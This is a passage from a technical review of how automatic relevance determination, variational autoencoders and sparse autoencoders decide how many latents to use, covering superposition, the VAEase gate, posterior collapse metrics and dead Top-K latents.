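Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case, with two on-off features stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder can read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It makes a mistake only when both are on, because they cancel. If each feature is on for 5% of inputs, independently of the other, this happens on 0.25% of inputs, and the decoder recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, no matter how rare the features are. An ARD fit to this layer would correctly show one dimension in use and none unused, but that dimension carries two features, each of which is off 95% of the time.

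Adding columns to an ordinary factor model wouldn't reveal the extra features. Shi and colleagues also describe three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the features are independent and each has variance $v$, the covariance of the activations is $1.5v$ in every direction, which is exactly what two independent factors at right angles would produce. A Gaussian factor model therefore fits equally well with two columns or three, and ARD removes the third. The activations themselves look quite different in the two cases. When only one feature is on at a time, they lie along three rays, and a ReLU decoder recovers all three features exactly. (It fails if all three are on equally, because their directions then cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input.)

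Some features are active often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies SAE latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) and argues that they aren't just training faults. A single relevance value describes such a latent better than it describes a latent that is active on one token in 10,000.

### Fixed and adaptive sparsity

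*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a representation can be sparse. Under fixed sparsity, the same latents are off for every input. Under adaptive sparsity, each input can have its own set of active latents. Suppose half the data vary along two directions and the other half along two different ones. A fixed representation needs four latents for every input, while an adaptive one needs only two at a time. ARD produces fixed sparsity, since a column with zero loadings has no effect on any input, while SAEs produce adaptive sparsity.

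Top-K, a common kind of SAE, keeps the $K$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Which latents it keeps can vary between inputs, but how many it keeps can't, even though a handwritten 1 probably needs fewer latents than an 8. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) replaces the fixed $K$ with sparsemax, a function that sets low scores to exactly zero, so the number of latents can vary with the input.

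An ordinary VAE could in principle be adaptive too, since its encoder chooses a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent on each input. Lu and colleagues explain why this usually fails. With a linear decoder $W$ and decoder noise variance $\gamma$, the expected reconstruction cost is

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert x - W\mu\rVert^2 + \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{2\gamma}\lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

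apart from a term that depends only on $\gamma$. A latent that carries no information returns to its prior, so its $\sigma_j$ is 1 and the decoder receives pure noise from it. As training improves the reconstructions, $\gamma$ shrinks and this noise becomes very expensive. The decoder can block it by setting the column $w_j$ to zero, but all inputs share that column, so the latent is then off for all of them. It also stops affecting the reconstruction, so training has no reason to make it informative again.

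Keeping the column open is costly as well. Adding the KL penalty to the cost above and minimising over $\sigma_j^2$ gives

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert w_j\rVert^2/\gamma}$$

The best variance doesn't depend on the input $x$, so it is the same even on inputs where the latent isn't useful. (The factor values in sparse factor analysis have the same property.) An open column therefore adds at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + \lVert w_j\rVert^2/\gamma)$ nats to the loss on every input. For a column of length 1 and $\gamma = 0.01$, that is 2.3 nats. If the latent helps on only 1% of inputs, it has to reduce the loss by more than 230 nats on each of them for the column to lower the average loss. A shorter column would add less, but the encoder would then need larger means on the inputs where the latent helps, which also increase the KL penalty.

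A nonlinear decoder could get around this by reserving a few latents to indicate which of the others are active. But that requires a complicated decoder, and a sufficiently flexible VAE can reproduce a finite training set perfectly from a single latent, whatever the structure of the data. The extra flexibility could therefore make the number of active latents meaningless.

### A gate for each latent

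Lu and colleagues propose a small change to the VAE, which they call VAEase. Before a sampled latent reaches the decoder, the network multiplies it by one minus its standard deviation:

$$\tilde{z}_j = (1 - \sigma_j)\,z_j$$

For an inactive latent, $\sigma_j$ is close to 1, so the decoder receives almost exactly zero instead of noise. For an active latent, $\sigma_j$ is small and the value passes through nearly unchanged. The noise variance that reaches the decoder is $(1-\sigma_j)^2\sigma_j^2$, which is zero when $\sigma_j$ is 0 or 1 and only 0.0081 when $\sigma_j = 0.1$. An open column now adds no penalty on inputs where its latent is inactive, because the latent can return to its prior without disturbing the reconstruction. The change adds no parameters.

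Giving the decoder $\sigma$ as an additional input wouldn't work, because the encoder could then pass information through $\sigma$ and the decoder could ignore $z$. The KL penalty for this stays bounded while the reconstruction improves, so training would do little to keep the representation sparse.

The main theorem concerns data on a union of manifolds, which are smooth shapes with a definite number of dimensions, such as a curve (one) or a curved surface (two). Different inputs may lie on different manifolds. The theorem assumes that there are at least as many latents as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions, and that the encoder means and the decoder change at a limited rate. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the reconstruction error of the best VAEase solutions also goes to zero, and on almost every input the number of active latents equals the dimension of that input's manifold. Lu and colleagues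 prove that for an ordinary VAE, there are data sets of this kind on which the number of active latents stays wrong for a substantial share of inputs. They argue that a VAE tends to use as many latents on every input as the sum of all the manifolds' dimensions, and prove this for some linear cases.

The main theorem describes global optima, which training may not reach. VAEase may have an advantage in reaching them, but the proof covers only a very simple case with one data point and a decoder whose directions are fixed and at right angles. In that case, VAEase has one minimum (ignoring changes of sign), while a comparable SAE can have $2^d$ minima for data with $d$ variables. The main theorem also covers only the number of active latents, so it doesn't guarantee that they correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

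### How well the gate works

Lu and colleagues tested the counts on two artificial data sets. One had 500,000 points divided among three flat four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. The other had four curved manifolds in 100 dimensions. The table shows how many active latents each method used on each manifold.

| Method | Three flat subspaces | Four curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
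| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| SAE with a penalty on absolute values | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |
| Top-K SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |

The VAE used 13 latents on all the flat subspaces, close to their total dimension of 12. This closely matches the theory's description of fixed sparsity. On the curved manifolds, the number of latents it used matched neither the individual dimensions nor their total of 30, so the theory for linear decoders is only a rough guide there.

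The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAEs. The Top-K SAE kept the right number of latents per input on the flat subspaces, four, but it kept different ones at different points of the same subspace. Lu and colleagues averaged each latent's activity over a whole subspace before counting, so these changes raised the count to as high as 10.

They then used 2,098,176 activation vectors, each with 512 dimensions, from the middle of a Pythia language model. Every method had 300 latents.

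| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on absolute values | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with a logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had the lowest error and used about a quarter as many latents per input as the VAE. This result is good evidence that fixed sparsity is a poor fit for language-model activations. It is weaker evidence about superposition, because 300 latents can't represent more features than a 512-dimensional layer has dimensions. Interpretability researchers normally use dictionaries several times larger than the layer. Lu and colleagues also did not check whether the latents had recognisable meanings.

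On images, relevance changed much less from input to input. For pairs of handwritten digits from different classes, an average of 0.49 latents were active in one image and not the other, although each image used about 16. The active set was thus nearly fixed, and an ordinary VAE needed only slightly more latents, 18. For pictures of clothing, the average difference between classes was larger, at 2.1 latents, and each image used about 12. One relevance value per latent would therefore lose little on the digits, but probably a lot on the language-model activations.

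### Noise before selection

Combining a VAE with an SAE can also fail badly. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a more obvious combination, in which the encoder gives each latent a mean and a variance, the network draws a random sample for each latent, and a Top-K rule keeps the largest samples. They hoped the noise would limit how much information each latent could carry and so push the dictionary towards more general features.

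Baker and Li trained the models on activations from a one-layer language model and repeated the main configurations with 13 random seeds. Each model had 2,048 latents for 512 dimensions and kept 256 latents per token. An ordinary Top-K SAE reproduced 0.900 of the variance in the activations. With learned noise, this fell to 0.329, even with the KL penalty at the lowest nonzero weight they tried. Removing the penalty raised it only to 0.351, which recovers 3.9% of the drop. The KL penalty drives overpruning in ordinary variational networks, but it explains almost none of the drop here.

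Sampling caused the damage. In a trained SAE without noise, the last latent that Top-K keeps typically exceeds the first one it rejects by only 0.0001. The smallest noise that the variational model allowed had a standard deviation of about 0.05, hundreds of times larger, so chance largely determined which latents were selected. Baker and Li ran the same token through the same trained model twice and compared the selected sets using the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number that appear in either set. The index ranged from 0.075 to 0.29, depending on the noise level. Two random selections would give 0.067. At 0.109, a typical value for one of the models, the two passes share about 50 of their 256 latents, compared with 32 by chance. In that model, 24% of the selected latents had a mean of exactly zero, so noise alone had selected them.

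Reconstruction improved steadily as the noise fell and the selections became more stable. At the lowest noise level, the model reproduced 0.749 of the variance, well below 0.900. This pattern supports the explanation for Top-K but does not hold for every selection rule. Baker and Li also tried JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Among models with similar numbers of active latents, the Jaccard index stayed near 0.71 while the share of variance reproduced ranged from 0.68 to 0.79, so something other than unstable selection must account for those differences. The strongest noise reduced the average number of active latents to 122, against a target of 256.

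With the variance fixed at 1, the released code skips the sampling step, and the KL penalty reduces to half the sum of the squared means. The model is then a Top-K SAE with a squared penalty on its activations, and it works well, reproducing 0.889 of the variance. One latent with value $c$ incurs a penalty proportional to $c^2$, while two latents with the same direction and value $c/2$ each incur half that penalty in total. The squared penalty therefore favors splitting a latent into duplicates and may create redundant latents, whereas Bishop's logarithmic ARD penalty merges duplicate columns.

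All these results come from one small language model, at one layer, with one dictionary size and one target for the number of active latents. The noise might affect larger models differently. Also, 256 latents per token is a lot for an SAE, and a smaller $K$ could leave a wider gap at the cut-off.

The failure of this model isn't evidence against VAEase, because the two designs use noise differently. In Baker and Li's model, the noise enters before the selection and helps decide which latents are active. In VAEase, the gate depends on $\sigma$, which the encoder computes deterministically from the input. Two passes on the same input therefore activate the same latents, and only their values vary slightly. Both results fit the explanation that noise from inactive latents does harm unless the network suppresses it. But neither paper tested VAEase with more latents than dimensions, so it is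 unclear whether the gate would work for the large dictionaries that superposition requires.

### Precisions for each group of inputs

A defender of ARD can reply that the method does not require one precision per component for the whole data set. Ghahramani and Beal already used separate precisions for each cluster, so a direction could be relevant in one cluster and absent from another. Their algorithm recovered six synthetic clusters that were much like the union of subspaces on which VAEs fail. *Dynamic Mixture of Finite Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2023) continues this approach with a prior that shrinks later columns more strongly, and also infers the number of clusters and the number of factors in each.

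If the groups are known, they can share loadings. *MOFA+* (Argelaguet, Arnol and colleagues, 2020) puts ARD priors on the factor values in each group of cells as well as on the loadings for each type of measurement. A factor can then keep its meaning across groups while being active in only some of them. On simulated data, this recovered the true pattern of activity more accurately than conventional Bayesian factor analysis. In 16,152 cells from mouse embryos at three stages of development, the method found seven factors that each explained at least 1% of the variance. A single overall relevance for each factor would have hidden whether its importance changed between stages. One factor, which tracks the formation of a tissue called mesoderm, explained more of the variation at later stages, while another was about equally important throughout.

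Group precisions work when there are only a few contexts. In superposition, almost every input can have its own combination of active features. With 1,000 features and ten active at a time, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible combinations, too many to treat each as a group.

### A precision for every value

In the limiting case, each input is its own group, and each factor value $f_{kj}$, for factor $k$ on input $j$, has its own precision $\alpha_{kj}$. If these precisions have gamma priors, averaging over them turns the Gaussian prior on $f_{kj}$ into a non-Gaussian one, a Student's t distribution, which puts more probability both near zero and far from it.

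Such a prior can favour superposition where a Gaussian one does not. Shi and colleagues review a result by Scherlis and colleagues for a simplified network, in which the best way to allocate dimensions depends on the features' kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred value divided by the square of its variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian. When it is above 3, the best arrangement can have features of intermediate importance share dimensions, while below 3 it gives each feature a whole dimension or none. An on-off feature has kurtosis above 3 if it is on for less than about 21% of inputs, and a Student's t distribution does whenever its kurtosis is finite. Ordinary factor analysis therefore goes wrong in the three-feature example because it assumes that factors are Gaussian. A prior that puts most of its probability near zero would favour three columns along the three rays, given enough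 data.

The older theory of ARD also applies when the dictionary is known, because finding the factor values for one input is then a regression, with dictionary directions as the features and factor values as the weights. Faul and Tipping's test determines, separately for each input, whether a latent should be on. By Wipf and Nagarajan's result for noiseless problems, ARD's best solution is the combination that reproduces the activation vector with the fewest latents, provided that combination is unique. ARD can therefore produce adaptive sparsity if the modeller applies it to the factor values instead of the loadings.

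Estimating relevance separately for each input would still switch on too many latents when there is noise. For 512 latents at right angles, of which 20 are active, the evidence test would pass about 32% of the 492 idle ones, or roughly 156 latents on every input. A spike-and-slab prior on the factor values is stricter. With a threshold of about three standard deviations, as in the sparse factor analysis example, only one or two idle latents would pass. Baker and Li also suggest a spike-and-slab prior as a possible remedy for their model, although they did not test it. Estimating relevance for each input also takes more computation, because it requires solving a separate optimisation problem every time, while a trained SAE encoder needs little more than one matrix multiplication.

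Even with adaptive factor values, the modeller must still decide which columns the dictionary should contain, and an overall relevance is the right quantity for that decision. A column's benefit is the total improvement in log likelihood over all inputs, so a rarely used column can be worth including if there are enough data. A rough BIC-style estimate penalises each loading by half the logarithm of the number of inputs that help determine it. Suppose a feature of a 512-dimensional layer is active on one input in 10,000. In two million inputs it appears 200 times, and the penalty for its column is about 1,360 nats, so the column must improve the log likelihood by an average of 6.8 nats per appearance to be worth including. With 20 million inputs, the required improvement falls to about 1 nat per appearance.

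## Does pruning find the right number of dimensions in a variational autoencoder?

The VAE is a natural test of ARD's logic beyond linear models. The modeller usually supplies more latents than the data seem to need, and training often leaves some unused. For a few artificial data sets, researchers know how many quantities vary, so they can compare that number with the number of latents in use. The two are sometimes close, but the number of latents in use also changes with the decoder's noise variance, the network architecture and even the starting point of training.

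### What an inactive latent looks like

Asperti (2018), in *Sparsity in Variational Autoencoders*, trained a VAE with 16 latents on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and eight of the latents became inactive. For a typical inactive latent, the variance $\sigma^2$ given by the encoder averaged 0.98 across images, and the mean $\mu$ had a variance of only about 0.0001, so the posterior was almost identical to the prior on every image. For one active latent, $\sigma^2$ averaged 0.006 and the variance of $\mu$ was 0.99. Setting the eight inactive latents to zero made no visible difference to the digits that the decoder generated.

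The two numbers add up to about 1 for active and inactive latents alike. This happens because the decoder can undo any rescaling of a latent, which leaves the KL penalty to determine its scale. Let $A$ be the average of $\mu^2$ over the data and $S$ the average of $\sigma^2$. Multiplying the latent by $c$ makes its average penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c^2(A + S) - \ln c^2 - \overline{\ln \sigma^2} - 1\right)$$

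where the bar denotes an average over the data. The penalty is smallest when $c^2(A+S) = 1$.

Most researchers call a latent active if the variance of its mean across the data exceeds 0.01, a rule that Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov published in 2016. *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes, 2026) recounts the two reasons for this rule. The variances in the original models fell into two widely separated groups, and removing the inactive latents changed the test log likelihood by less than 0.06 nats. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) instead defines a latent as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior is below 0.01 on at least 99% of inputs.

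Both rules can miss a latent that matters on only a few inputs. If the latent's mean is 1 on 0.5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance of the mean is about 0.005, so the latent counts as inactive under the first rule. It also counts as collapsed under the second, however informative it is on that 0.5%. If the mean on those inputs is 2, the latent counts as active under the first rule but still as collapsed under the second.

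### The linear case

With a linear decoder and a single noise variance $s^2$, a VAE is probabilistic PCA with an encoder attached. Lucas and colleagues proved that its highest possible ELBO equals the highest log likelihood of the PCA model. At that optimum the decoder's columns are orthogonal, which makes the latents independent in the exact posterior, so the VAE's independence assumption doesn't lower the ELBO below the log likelihood. The assumption also rules out rotated solutions, because only the principal components themselves give the highest ELBO.

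For a direction with sample variance $\lambda$ and a fixed noise variance $s^2$, the best decoder column has squared length $\lambda - s^2$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $s^2$, and zero otherwise. A latent with a nonzero column has a posterior variance of $s^2/\lambda$ and an average KL penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda/s^2)$. If $\lambda$ is four times $s^2$, the posterior variance is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.69 nats. As $\lambda$ falls towards $s^2$, the posterior variance rises to 1 and the penalty falls to zero, which is posterior collapse.

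The VAE therefore keeps any direction with a ratio $\lambda/s^2$ above 1, regardless of the amount of data, whereas the ratio that Bishop's ARD algorithm requires rises as the sample shrinks. This is because VAE training finds a single best value for each decoder weight and applies the KL penalty only to the latents, while ARD also accounts for uncertainty about the weights, which is greater in small samples. With few data points, a linear VAE would keep some directions that contain only noise.

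A linear VAE doesn't estimate how many dimensions the data support, whether the noise variance $s^2$ is learned or fixed. The best value of $s^2$ is the average sample variance of the directions that the model leaves out, and the directions it includes all have more variance than that (apart from ties). A linear VAE that learns $s^2$ therefore uses every latent it has, just as maximum likelihood kept all nine columns in Bishop's first experiment. If the modeller fixes $s^2$, the number of latents it uses depends on the chosen value.

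The variational approximation also doesn't cause collapse in the linear model. Lucas and colleagues proved that the ELBO adds no local maxima to those of the exact likelihood. When the noise variance $s^2$ is fixed, a column stays at zero only if no omitted direction has variance greater than $s^2$, so the collapsed solution is the best one for that noise level. If training can also change $s^2$, it can escape the collapsed solution by reducing $s^2$ and learning the missing direction at the same time.

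### When every latent collapses

A related threshold applies to nonlinear networks. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the state in which every latent's posterior equals its prior and the decoder always outputs the average input. They found that this state is stable if $s^2$ exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, the variance along the first principal component of the data. Many VAEs also multiply the KL penalty by a weight $\beta$, which changes the condition to $\beta s^2 > \lambda_{\max}$. The condition is the same for every architecture because only the linear part of a small change to the encoder or decoder affects stability.

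Li and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial Gaussian data, small grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The predicted thresholds were 1, 23.78 and 22.15 respectively, and in each case all the latents collapsed at about that value. The Fashion-MNIST test used a convolutional network and varied $\beta$ instead of $s^2$.

When the condition holds, small changes can't improve on the collapsed state, but a nonlinear decoder might still have a better solution further away. The condition also predicts when the last latent disappears, but not how many survive below the threshold. Li and colleagues' results suggest that latents collapse one after another as $s^2$ rises, as they do in the linear case. The four largest variances in their artificial data were 1, 0.90, 0.82 and 0.74, so the linear rule predicts that two latents survive at $s^2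 = 0.85$.

### Adding an explicit ARD prior

In *Automatic Relevance Determination For Deep Generative Models*, Karaletsos and Rätsch (2015) multiplied each latent by a relevance weight before it reached the decoder. They gave each weight a zero-mean Gaussian prior and learned the prior's variance by maximising the ELBO. They tested it on 1,965 photographs of a face, with 50 or 100 latents and networks of two sizes. An ordinary VAE kept between 16 and 27 latents, while the ARD version kept eight or nine in all four settings and had a higher test likelihood each time. With 100 latents and the smaller network, the log likelihood was 687 with ARD and 653 without it. Pruning evidently didn't reduce the test likelihood in these experiments, but nobody knows the true dimension of the photographs.

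The relevance weights add their own penalty. If the approximate posterior of a weight has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the best prior variance is $m^2 + v$, which leaves a KL penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + m^2/v)$. For a weight whose mean is ten standard deviations from zero, this is 2.3 nats. The published objective subtracts the penalty once for every image, but it should be subtracted only once for the whole data set, because all the images share the same weights. If the program followed the published formula, it pruned more than standard ARD would, and more data didn't make it prune less.

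*RENs* (Iyer, Bhalodia and Elhabian, 2022) puts the ARD prior on the latents themselves, with a gamma hyperprior on the precisions. A second encoder estimates the precisions from a whole batch of inputs. To count the relevant latents, *RENs* ranks them by prior variance and keeps enough to account for 95% of the total.

*ARD-VAE* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) uses the same kind of prior but estimates it without an extra network. In every training epoch, the method sets aside about 10,000 inputs, encodes them, and makes each latent's prior variance equal to the average squared value of its encoded samples. After training, it scores each latent by multiplying this variance by the decoder's average squared sensitivity to that latent, and keeps enough latents to account for 99% of the total score.

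Both methods were tested on dSprites, a set of artificial images that each show one simple shape. Saha and colleagues also used 3D Shapes, whose images show an object in a coloured room. The papers give six known factors for dSprites, and 3D Shapes also has six.

| Data set | Method | Latents supplied | Latents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | RENs | 10 | 7 |
| dSprites | RENs | 15 | 9 |
| dSprites | ARD-VAE | 10 | 5.8 |
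| 3D Shapes | ARD-VAE | 10 | 6.4 |
| MNIST | RENs | 16 | 6 |
| MNIST | RENs | 32 | 11 |
| MNIST | ARD-VAE, main network | 16 | 12.8 |
| MNIST | ARD-VAE, main network | 64 | 12.4 |
| MNIST | ARD-VAE, second network | 16 | 8.0 |
| MNIST | ARD-VAE, third network | 32 | 15.6 |

The ARD-VAE figures, averaged over five runs, are close to six on both artificial data sets, and Saha and colleagues report similar results when they gave the network up to 30 latents. This is the best evidence that pruning can recover a known dimension, but six isn't quite the right target for dSprites. One of its six factors is colour, and every shape is white, so only five factors vary. Another is orientation, which runs through a full circle. A single latent can't represent a circle without a break, so a network might reasonably use two. The number of latents a good VAE needs can therefore differ from the number of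 factors, even in artificial data.

On MNIST, the number of dimensions ARD-VAE finds barely changes with the number of latents supplied, but it ranges from about 8 to 16 across three networks. The number therefore depends on the network as well as the data, although Saha and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to architecture. The method did train successfully on all three networks.

The learned prior in ARD-VAE adds no pruning pressure in principle. Setting a latent's prior variance to $A + S$ makes its average KL penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln(A+S) - \overline{\ln\sigma^2})$. An ordinary VAE can reach the same penalty by rescaling the latent until $A + S = 1$ and having the decoder undo the rescaling. The number of latents kept therefore depends mainly on the network and on $\beta$, which Saha and colleagues tuned to reach a desired reconstruction error. Bishop instead put the precisions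 on the loadings and fixed the variance of the factors at one, so rescaling the factors could not cancel the shrinkage.

Saha and colleagues had difficulty because the learned variances of collapsed latents were low but not zero, and varied from latent to latent. The same argument explains this. When a latent's posterior matches its prior, the KL penalty is zero whatever their shared variance is, so training does little to shrink the variance further. Multiplying the variance by the decoder's sensitivity solves the problem, because the product doesn't change when the latent is rescaled.

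RENs lacks such a correction, which may be one reason its counts are less stable. Iyer and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the random batches used to estimate the precisions may not represent all the variation in the data. The 95% rule can also keep too many latents. On one toy data set with a single real dimension, the two latents had relevances of 0.2 and 0.8. If these are precisions, the less important latent has 20% of the total variance, so the rule would keep both.

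### What the collapse metrics miss

Studies may disagree partly because they count dimensions differently. To check this, Clapham and colleagues trained 180 autoencoders of four types on three image data sets. In 96 of them, the latents split clearly into a collapsed group and an informative one. The usual variance rule and a rule based on the entropy (unpredictability) of the latent's mean disagreed on only 52 of about 5,900 latents. The gap between the two groups was so wide that almost any threshold inside it gave the same answer.

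The common metrics are closely related mathematically, but each has a weakness.

| Metric | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the mean | How much the latent's mean changes between inputs | Its threshold is meaningless unless something fixes the latent's scale |
| KL divergence | How far the posterior is from the prior | It can stay large because of $\sigma^2$ even if the mean hardly changes |
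| Entropy of the mean | How unpredictable the mean is | A latent that switches between two values can look collapsed |
| Mutual information | How much information survives the sampling noise | Its simple link to the variance fails if $\sigma^2$ changes from input to input |

None of them shows what a latent's remaining variation represents. Clapham and colleagues trained a VAE with 128 latents on dSprites, and 118 of the latents collapsed. They rescaled the encoder's means to equal variance and trained linear classifiers on them. Adding the collapsed latents to the active ones improved accuracy by 7 percentage points for the shape's scale and by 18 to 22 points for its position. Even without rescaling, a classifier using only the collapsed latents identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

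This doesn't mean that the VAE was using them. The decoder receives samples, and in a collapsed latent the noise is much larger than the differences between means. When Clapham and colleagues gave their classifiers sampled values, accuracy on the collapsed latents fell to chance. If a latent's mean has a variance of 0.01 and its noise has a variance of 1, a sample can carry at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1.01)$, or about 0.005 nats, of information about the image. Some of the improvement may also come from giving a linear classifier many more functions of the image to combine. The control didn't rule this out, because it added random noise instead of other functions of the image. Still, anyone who uses the encoder's means for another task could lose useful information by deleting latents that the decoder doesn't use.

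### Useful regularisation or lost information

Asperti considers inactive latents a benefit because the KL penalty makes the network concentrate on the most important features, which reduces overfitting. For a given architecture, the data seem to have an intrinsic dimension, so a designer can add latents until some become inactive and then remove those. Clapham and colleagues' results on MNIST fit this advice. Their VAE used all 10 latents when it had 10, and about 11 when it had 128.

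Asperti also tested what makes a latent switch off by adding increasing noise to an active one and training the network for another epoch after each increase. The latent collapsed suddenly once it reduced the reconstruction loss by less than its KL penalty. It became useful again several epochs after Asperti removed the noise. This suggests that collapse is partly reversible, whereas *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* reports that inactive units are almost impossible to revive. But a latent that had already learned something may be easier to revive than one that never did.

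The comparison between architectures gives less support to Asperti's reading. A convolutional network, which processes local patches of an image, left only three of 16 latents inactive on MNIST, compared with eight in the simpler network. Asperti also thought it generally reconstructed images more precisely. At least some of the simpler network's inactive latents could have carried useful information with a better encoder and decoder.

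Researchers who study posterior collapse treat this lost information as more important. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, separates collapse that the data make unavoidable from collapse that the KL penalty causes. The corner pixels of MNIST images carry no information, for example, so some latents in a large VAE will have nothing to encode. When the KL penalty is the cause, it increases a latent's noise, which weakens the signal that would train the decoder to use that latent. Demisse therefore gives the decoder less noise than the encoder specifies, but still calculates the KL penalty from the original $\sigma^2$. On black-and-white MNIST images, this raised the number of active latents from 14 to 29 out of 30 and improved the reported negative log likelihood from 97.2 to 78.4 nats.

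That improvement is weaker evidence of lost information than it looks. At the setting Demisse used, the noise variance that reaches the decoder is about 0.01. With an original $\sigma$ of 0.4, a KL penalty based on the actual noise would be about 1.3 nats higher per latent, or nearly 40 nats for 30 latents. If the reported score uses the original penalty, as the training objective does, adding the missing nats would more than cancel the 19-nat gain. The extra latents may be active largely because the objective's KL penalty for them is too small. The same setting also produced worse random samples on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, although a milder setting improved them.

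A powerful decoder complicates both readings. Demisse also tested a decoder that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, so it can describe much of an image without any latents. Two such models had almost the same likelihood score (3.52 and 3.49 bits per dimension), but one relied on its latents 6.2 times as much as the other. An inactive latent in such a model may only mean that the network stores the same structure elsewhere.

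### Changing the noise and the starting point

If inactive latents are surplus, training from different starting points should leave about the same number active, and runs with more active latents shouldn't have a higher ELBO. But if latents are inactive because training failed, runs with more of them should have a lower ELBO. *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai and Wang, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect some failures. It proves that even a small nonlinear change to a linear decoder can create bad local minima, and that similar minima in deeper networks can make a VAE discard information along every latent.

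Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on MNIST, either fixing the noise variance or learning it from different starting values. The active counts below are calculated from their reported percentages of collapsed latents, averaged over five runs. The ELBO is measured on the training data, and higher is better.

| Noise variance | Active latents | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 20 | −1450 |
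| Fixed at 1 | 145 | −1022 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 194 | −3697 |
| Learned, starting at 10 | 53 | −1022 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 104 | −1011 |
| Learned, starting at 0.1 | 142 | −1025 |
| Learned, starting at 0.01 | 154 | −1031 |

Results with fixed noise variances confirm that the variance largely controls how many dimensions the network keeps. With the variance fixed at 10, the network lost real information. Even after Lucas and colleagues later adjusted the variance to suit what that network had learned, its ELBO rose only to −1098, 87 nats below the best.

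When the noise variance was learned, it ended between 1.18 and 1.32 in all four cases, but the number of active latents ranged from 53 to 154. Starting the variance at 10 left 51 fewer active latents than starting it at 1 and an ELBO 11 nats lower, which looks like failed training. Starting it at 0.01 left 50 more active latents than starting it at 1, but the ELBO was 20 nats lower, so the extra active latents did not improve the ELBO. These counts are far above the other MNIST results, probably because Lucas and colleagues added random noise to every pixel and stretched the pixel scale, which gives a VAE more variation to encode.

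On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, models with very different numbers of active latents had nearly the same ELBO, so the training objective doesn't identify one right number for these images. With 500 latents, starting the learned noise variance at 1 left about 226 active, and starting it at 0.1 left about 356. The average ELBOs were −50,631 and −50,647, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

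Lucas and colleagues also tried starting with no KL penalty and increasing it gradually, a popular remedy for collapse. The latents typically still collapsed once the penalty reached full strength. This suggests that the objective itself favours much of the pruning, at least near the solutions that training reaches.

For a cleaner test, a researcher could generate data from a known nonlinear decoder, then start some runs at that decoder and others at random weights, with the same noise variance and architecture. If the runs that start at the true decoder also switch off real latents, and their ELBO rises as they do, the objective is causing the pruning. If they keep those latents and end with a higher ELBO than the random runs, the random runs failed to find a better solution. Repeating the test with more data would show whether the VAE keeps additional weak latents as the sample grows, as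 ARD does, or whether its threshold stays the same, as the linear theory predicts.

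## Do dead features in sparse autoencoders show surplus capacity or failed training?

The number of latents still in use in an SAE is usually not the number the data need. Many dead latents are dead before training starts, and the standard training loss does not account for whether a latent is worth keeping. An SAE with thousands of dead latents therefore differs from a factor model that ARD has pruned, although in both cases the modeller supplied more components than the fit ended up using.

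### How a latent dies under Top-K

A Top-K SAE scores every latent on each input and keeps only the $k$ largest positive scores. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) describes the $k$th largest score as a cutoff. A latent just below it contributes nothing, like one far below it. Most of the public SAEs that Li studied, trained on the small language model Pythia-70M, keep 16 of 32,768 latents per token. If such an SAE used all its latents equally often, each would be active on one token in 2,048.

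The same rule stops an unselected latent from learning. Let $w_j$ be the encoder weights of latent $j$, $p_j = w_j \cdot (x - b)$ its score, $z_j$ its value after selection and $d_j$ its decoder direction. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, the gradients of the squared error are

$$\frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial d_j} = -2 z_j\, e, \qquad \frac{\partial \lVert e \rVert^2}{\partial w_j} = -2\,(e \cdot d_j)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial p_j}\,(x - b)$$

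For an unselected latent, $z_j$ and $\partial z_j/\partial p_j$ are zero, so both gradients are zero, even when $e \cdot d_j$ is large, meaning the latent's direction would have removed much of the error. If Top-K never selects a latent, the latent's own weights don't change. It can become active again only if other parameters change, for example if the scores of the live latents fall or the shared bias $b$ moves.

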